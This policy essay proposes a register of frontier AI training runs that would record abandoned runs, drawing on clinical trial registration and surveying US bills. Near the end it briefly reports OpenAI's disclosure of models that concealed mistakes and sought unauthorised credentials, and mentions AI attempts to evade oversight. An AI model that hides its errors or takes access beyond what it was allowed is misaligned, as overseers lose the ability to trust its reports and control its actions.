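If a regulator published yearly totals of runs started, released and abandoned, a question writer could drop the list of newspapers and ask, "What share of the runs begun in 2027 will the regulator report as abandoned?" In the ten-run example the answer would be 60%. A yes-or-no question about whether any runs were abandoned would resolve as No if the reported total were zero. Metaculus staff could check the totals in minutes, and the site normally rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

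The totals would cover only the developers that report to that regulator. Two regulators might also count the same run, so forecasters could not simply add their figures. No regulator appears to publish such totals yet, and one that receives reports from very few developers might withhold them to avoid identifying a company.

Neither the platform's staff nor the forecasters can read a confidential filing, so they cannot use it to settle the question. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, one or more people with authority to decide the answer. An official who had seen the filings could in principle serve on one. But resolving the question as Yes would reveal that a run had failed, which the confidentiality rules are meant to prevent. Anyone else at the company or the regulator with access to the filings could also forecast with near certainty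 while other forecasters guessed.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours public disclosure over reports to the government alone, arguing that public information helps outside researchers and policymakers respond. It accepts that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable only for the government. Forecasters have a narrower reason to favour public disclosure, since their forecasts can be scored only against a record that everyone can read.

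## Drafting a duty that covers failed runs

Medicine had a problem with unreported failures long before AI did. Drug companies and universities published the trials that worked but often not the others, so doctors saw a biased sample. Governments and medical journals responded by requiring researchers to register each trial at its start, under a permanent number, so that others could see when a result was missing. Researchers have since measured how well this worked, which makes trial registration the closest tested precedent for reporting training runs.

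### What trial registration achieved

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public database, opened in 2000. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials that researchers did not register before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 federal law required registration of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest safety stage. It also required sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for a trial) to post results, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Under the rules that implement the law, a sponsor that stops a trial early must mark it as terminated and briefly state why.

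*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what the journals published about the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published as failures. A doctor who read the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive. The published versions exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32% overall.

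Turner and colleagues could make this comparison only because a regulator held the full list. But all 12 drugs had won approval, so the study leaves out drugs that companies abandoned, much as lists of released models leave out abandoned runs. The team also could not tell whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, two (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Researchers might have presented several of these as successes if they could have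 chosen the main outcome after seeing the data.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that registration caused the large drop. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care had improved, so new treatments had a harder standard to beat, and researchers may already have found the treatments that were easiest to discover. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry co-funding made no difference to the odds of a benefit. But they had no unregistered trials from the same years for comparison, so they showed only an association.

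A register of training runs would have the same problem. If it opened in 2028 and the known failure rate jumped, officials could not tell whether more runs were failing or developers were just reporting more of the failures. They would need several years of filings under unchanged rules before they could identify a real trend.

A legal duty also doesn't guarantee reporting. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64%), but only 1,722 (41%) within the year allowed. On-time reporting had not improved since July 2018. The government could fine late sponsors for each day of delay but had not yet fined any. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did far better than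 sponsors with few. These differences are mildly encouraging for AI, since the largest runs are carried out by a few rich developers with many lawyers.

### When to file, and for which runs

A duty to register could apply when a developer plans a run or when it starts one. Plans can change. Anthropic recently postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. If developers had to register plans, officials would have to distinguish postponements like this one from cancellations. Requiring notice at the start of a run would avoid most of that work, but officials would have no time to ask questions before training begins. That drawback matters for safety but not for counting failures.

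Notice of a training run should be due on or before the run's first day. The 2007 law gives sponsors 21 days after the first patient enrols to register a trial. Under the same deadline, the example run would perform about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP before notice was due, and a developer that gave up in the second week could say that its notice had never been due.

Drafters also have to choose between planned and actual compute. Only a test based on plans covers the example run, but a developer could plan for just under 10^26, stop if the model disappoints and extend the run if it does well. The register would include only the successes. Requiring a report as soon as either test is met does not close this loophole, because the stopped run would meet neither.

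A company-wide test would be harder to game. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests triggering regulation by a developer's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. A developer above that level could have to file for every run over, say, 10^25 FLOP, whatever it hoped the run would reach. This test could miss a start-up that might spend little until one enormous run that fails, so a careful drafter would keep the compute test as well. This would mean more filings and more argument about which experiments count.

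### The run's number and its target

Each run needs its own permanent number so that officials can match its beginning with its end. A run that restarts from a saved copy after a hardware fault keeps its number. A run that starts from fresh weights or from the weights of an earlier run gets a new one. In the latter case, the notice also names the earlier run, whereas under the European rules the developer would file nothing new.

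Run numbers should be random, because sequential numbers would reveal how many runs came before. Developers will sometimes struggle to decide where one run ends and the next begins, particularly when they merge weights from several models, so the office that keeps the register would have to publish examples.

Officials need a target, equivalent to the main outcome of a clinical trial, to recognise a run that finished but fell short. The developer would name one or two measures it will use to judge the run, with a target value and a date for each.

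The developer's statement of its target for the run is the most sensitive item on the form, because it describes what the company thinks it can build next. One solution is for the developer to keep the statement and file only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the run ends, the developer hands over the statement and the office checks it against the code. The disadvantage is that officials can't tell whether the target is vague until it is too late to object.

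### The closing report

A closing report on how a registered run ended is the part of the duty that no existing law requires. It would give the last day of training, the number of operations performed and one of three outcomes: completed, abandoned, or continued under another registration number. It would also record whether the model met its target, why the run ended if it ended early, and what happened to the weights.

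Checkboxes are a better way to collect the reasons for a failed run than written explanations. The options could include weak performance, technical faults, cost, a better use for the chips, a safety or security problem, and a legal or commercial decision. Officials can total the answers, which reveal nothing about the developer's methods. But a developer will be tempted to tick the least embarrassing reason, and "a better use for the chips" is nearly always true when a model disappoints. Asking for every reason that applies would help a little.

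Enforcement relies mainly on the expected end date in the opening notice. Once that date passes, the developer must file either a closing report or a new date. Filing neither is a breach, which an official can see on a list. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's figures suggest that somebody also has to chase developers that miss the deadline and be willing to fine them.

### Who reads the filings, and what the public sees

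The obvious office to receive the reports is the Commerce Department's AI testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. The center has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A register that depends on honest yearly totals would not be safe in an office that no longer publishes its work.

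Security agencies would guard the filings more closely and publish less. The administration has already chosen to keep its rules for reviewing new models private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, objecting that the rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know its contents.

A statistical agency such as the Census Bureau may be better suited than either to receive the reports. It already runs compulsory surveys of businesses, and federal law makes it a crime for its staff to leak the answers. When an agency collects data under the government's main statistical confidentiality law, officials also cannot use a company's answers against it. These protections would give developers less reason to distort their answers. The drawback is that an official who read something alarming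 in a filing could not pass it to anyone with the power to act, so this choice suits a register meant to measure failure but not one meant to prevent accidents.

The agency should first publish yearly totals of runs begun, completed and abandoned. If only three companies file, each could subtract its own runs from the totals and guess at the other two companies' figures, so the agency would have to combine years or withhold some figures.

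Entries for individual runs could follow after a delay. Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest runs at about fourfold a year, and at that pace a record-breaking run would be an eighth the size of the largest runs 18 months later. By then, news that it failed would be much less useful to a rival. Trial registration already allows delays. A sponsor seeking a drug's first approval can delay posting results for up to two more years, and the database normally withholds entries for devices that the FDA has not yet cleared. But an 18-month delay would leave policymakers judging the state of AI from old runs.

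### A draft clause and a completed form

A clause that makes these choices, using the compute test alone for simplicity, might read:

> (a) A developer shall file an opening notice with the Office before it begins a training run that it plans to carry past 10^26 operations. If a run passes 10^26 operations without a notice, the developer shall file one within two days. (b) A run ends when the developer completes it, abandons it or suspends it for more than 30 days. Within 30 days after a run ends, the developer shall file a closing report. (c) Within 30 days after the expected end date in a notice, the developer shall file a closing report or a new expected end date. (d) The Office shall publish yearly totals of runs begun, completed and abandoned, without identifying any developer. It shall publish each run's entry 18 months after the closing report, omitting the developer's name, the target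 and the reasons for ending the run.

The table shows the form as the developer in the example would complete it. The target is invented.

| Item | Entry | Published after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening notice, due by 1 March** | | |
| Run number | 7K4Q92 | Yes |
| Developer | Company name and contact | No |
| Expected dates | 1 March to 28 June | Yes |
| Planned compute | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, rounded |
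| Method | 50,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second, 35% utilisation, 120 days | No |
| Earlier runs whose weights it uses | None | Yes |
| Target (sealed) | Ten points above the company's last model on its internal coding test by 28 June, and halfway there by 15 April | No |
| **Closing report, due by 19 May** | | |
| Last day of training | 19 April | Yes |
| Compute performed | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, rounded |
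| Outcome | Abandoned | Yes |
| Target | Missed the level set for 15 April by four points | No |
| Reasons | Weak performance, better use for the chips | No |
| Weights | Kept, not in use | No |

If the developer had filed nothing after the opening notice, the run would have become overdue on 28 July. An official would then have had a date, a number and the name of someone to call. Officials could check a doubtful answer against cloud providers' records, where the law gives them access.

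### Objections

The most serious objection is that reporting could expose trade secrets. A drug company can publish a failed trial without much fear because a patent protects its molecule. An AI developer relies mainly on secrecy, so disclosure would harm it more than the medical precedent suggests. The form above therefore leaves out architecture, data and training method, and the reasons for a failure are never published. A rival would eventually learn that somebody failed at a certain size, which is somewhat useful, but not what they tried.

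The statute must also state the publication date from the beginning. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed trade secrets a company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a government file of large runs would attract spies, and this objection is harder to answer. Sealing the targets and leaving out the location of the chips would help, but a foreign government could still learn from the file how many large runs each American company had under way and when they should finish. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, supports reporting of serious incidents with internal models, but notes that published details could help attackers. A "security problem"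 box on a closing report carries the same risk while the weakness is still open, which is another reason to keep the reasons given in these reports confidential.

The burden is small. Commerce estimated that its much longer 2024 proposal would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and a developer could fill in this form in an afternoon from figures it already has. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose proposals Noahpinion published, says a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs, which is a harder test to pass. A developer that stops runs whenever its monitors find something worrying will abandon more of them than a reckless one. The yearly totals should count these safety stops separately from runs abandoned because the model was weak, or cautious developers will look incompetent.

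Some opponents would see a notice as the first step towards a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has already accused the administration of building a "de facto licensing regime" for model releases, according to Fortune. The draft clause creates no licence, since a developer can proceed after filing and nobody can refuse permission, but opponents could still suspect that a later Congress would use the list of runs to impose conditions. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay on AI that improves itself, argues against safety standards for now because policymakers probably could not design them well. That argument is weaker against a register, which requires no judgement about what is safe, and it could even support collecting facts first.

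Lawsuits are a more practical fear. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, who thinks an AI transparency bill is more about creating avenues for litigation than about transparency. Investors might well sue a company that praised its progress in public while reporting failures in private. Congress could bar the use of filings in private suits, as it has for responses to some statistical surveys, but that would also protect a company that had misled its investors.

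Companies could also argue that the duty compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts have been wary of laws that make companies publish opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Courts are more lenient about reports to a regulator. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court upheld a rule that investment managers must disclose their holdings to the securities regulator. The date and the number of operations are plain facts, and under the draft clause the contestable items, such as the reason for failure, go only to the office. The duty would probably survive, but it would be harder to defend if named companies' reasons were published.

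Targets are the weakest part of the scheme, because a developer can set one it is bound to meet, such as an improvement on any one of forty tests. The law could require developers to report the target their managers used when approving the budget, and an auditor could check the reported target against the budget papers. Some developers would still put an easy target in those papers. Officials should treat the number of missed targets as a minimum and rely more on the number of abandoned runs, which doesn't depend on a target.

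Training runs also fit the medical model badly. Researchers fix a trial's main outcome before it starts and rarely change it. Engineers change the data mix, the length of the run and sometimes its purpose as results come in, and a run meant to produce a flagship model can end up producing the teacher for a smaller one. The register could accept dated amendments and keep the original beside them, so that readers could see, for example, that a developer lowered its target in week six after a bad result in week five. Researchers sometimes change a trial's plan midway under rules they wrote in advance, but few developers could write such rules for a run at a scale nobody has tried. Readers will therefore sometimes mistake an honest change of direction for an excuse.

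### Current proposals in Washington

Few current proposals are built around individual training runs. CSIS finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks, which describe a company's procedures. The table compares the main proposals against the two facts a register would record.

| Proposal | Would the government learn that a run had begun? | Would it learn that the developer had abandoned it? |
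|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No | Only if the Commerce Secretary stopped it or a covered incident occurred |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Large runs would be illegal during a pause | No known duty |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No known duty | Only through an incident report |
| Amodei's principles | Yes, if the risk assessment goes to officials | Perhaps, through evaluators inside the company |
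| Americans for Responsible Innovation, October framework | Perhaps, through disclosures about AI's role in development | No known duty |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Yes, if developers file them with officials | No, though the filings would stop |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the most developed proposal. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) lists a public transparency report when a developer deploys a model, registration of large developers, yearly audits and incident reports, but no notice when a training run starts or ends.

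The definitions would make it difficult to add a duty that covers failed runs. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model must have been "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example model meets neither condition. The bill also copies California's phrase about initiating training but omits the words about how much compute the developer intends to use.

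Two of its provisions would still apply to unreleased models. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. It would probably come across an abandoned run, but its job is to assess catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive each suspension order, but it would not hear about a run that the developer itself abandoned.

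The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state that wanted closing reports would have to argue that the outcome of a run falls outside those subjects. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, says the new office would be underpowered and could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

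Trahan is now rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require developers to report more safety incidents. It would also require them to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people, and to let auditors examine it. Depending on the wording, a developer that used AI heavily in a failed run might have to disclose that use.

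The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An abandoned model never earns anything, so the bill could not cover it.

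The much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid training systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Developers would have to abandon every large run in progress, so officials would already know why those runs ended. The published accounts mention no duty to report runs that fail for other reasons.

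Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the bill's provisions as testing, safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports to Commerce. The framework behind the draft would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover a heavily funded start-up that the state laws mostly exempt, but the reports it requires concern risks and new models.

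On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes assessments that companies must complete before they train or internally deploy an advanced model. If the law required companies to send those assessments to a regulator, officials would learn of a run before it began.

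The evaluators matter more for failures because they would have access similar to an employee's, so they would normally hear when a team gave up on a model. A law could require them to record it, so that a closing report could be checked against an independent record. But Amodei's outline is about danger, and an evaluator looking for dangerous models has little reason to write up a weak one. Anthropic voluntarily announced that it had postponed a run and gave a reason, but that was easy to do because the delay reflects well on the company.

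In its May *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to consider compulsory reports under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which contains the section that Biden's order used. The reports would cover only cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The group's August blueprint added safety standards and independent assessments. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

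*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the October framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This requirement comes closest to covering what happens inside a training run, but a company could comply fully by describing the share of its engineering that AI does, without listing its runs. An abandoned run would probably appear only if the company chose it as an example.

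OpenAI proposed in September that developers should have to make a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If developers had to write one at each stage of training, a regulator that received these documents would have a good, dated record of a run's progress. But a developer that abandoned a run would not need permission to continue, so its filings would stop, and officials would have to guess whether the run had failed, paused or finished. Adding a sentence that requires a final filing when training ends for any reason would fix this.

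OpenAI also began a voluntary scheme that month for tracking and reporting misbehaviour by its models. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that the company disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including models that concealed mistakes and sought unauthorised credentials. The scheme does not cover runs that are merely disappointing. Nor does a federal bill described by CNA, which would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

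None of these proposals, as their sponsors have described them, would require a developer to report abandoning a run because the model was weak. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) expected none of the bills to pass in 2026 and thought even a Democratic Congress would need some Republican votes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

A closing report would be easiest to add to Trahan's rewrite of her bill, because the bill already has a register of developers, an office to receive filings and a system of audits, and she has not yet published the new text. She would also have to extend the definition of a frontier model to runs in progress, which she could do with California's wording, "has used, or intends to use".
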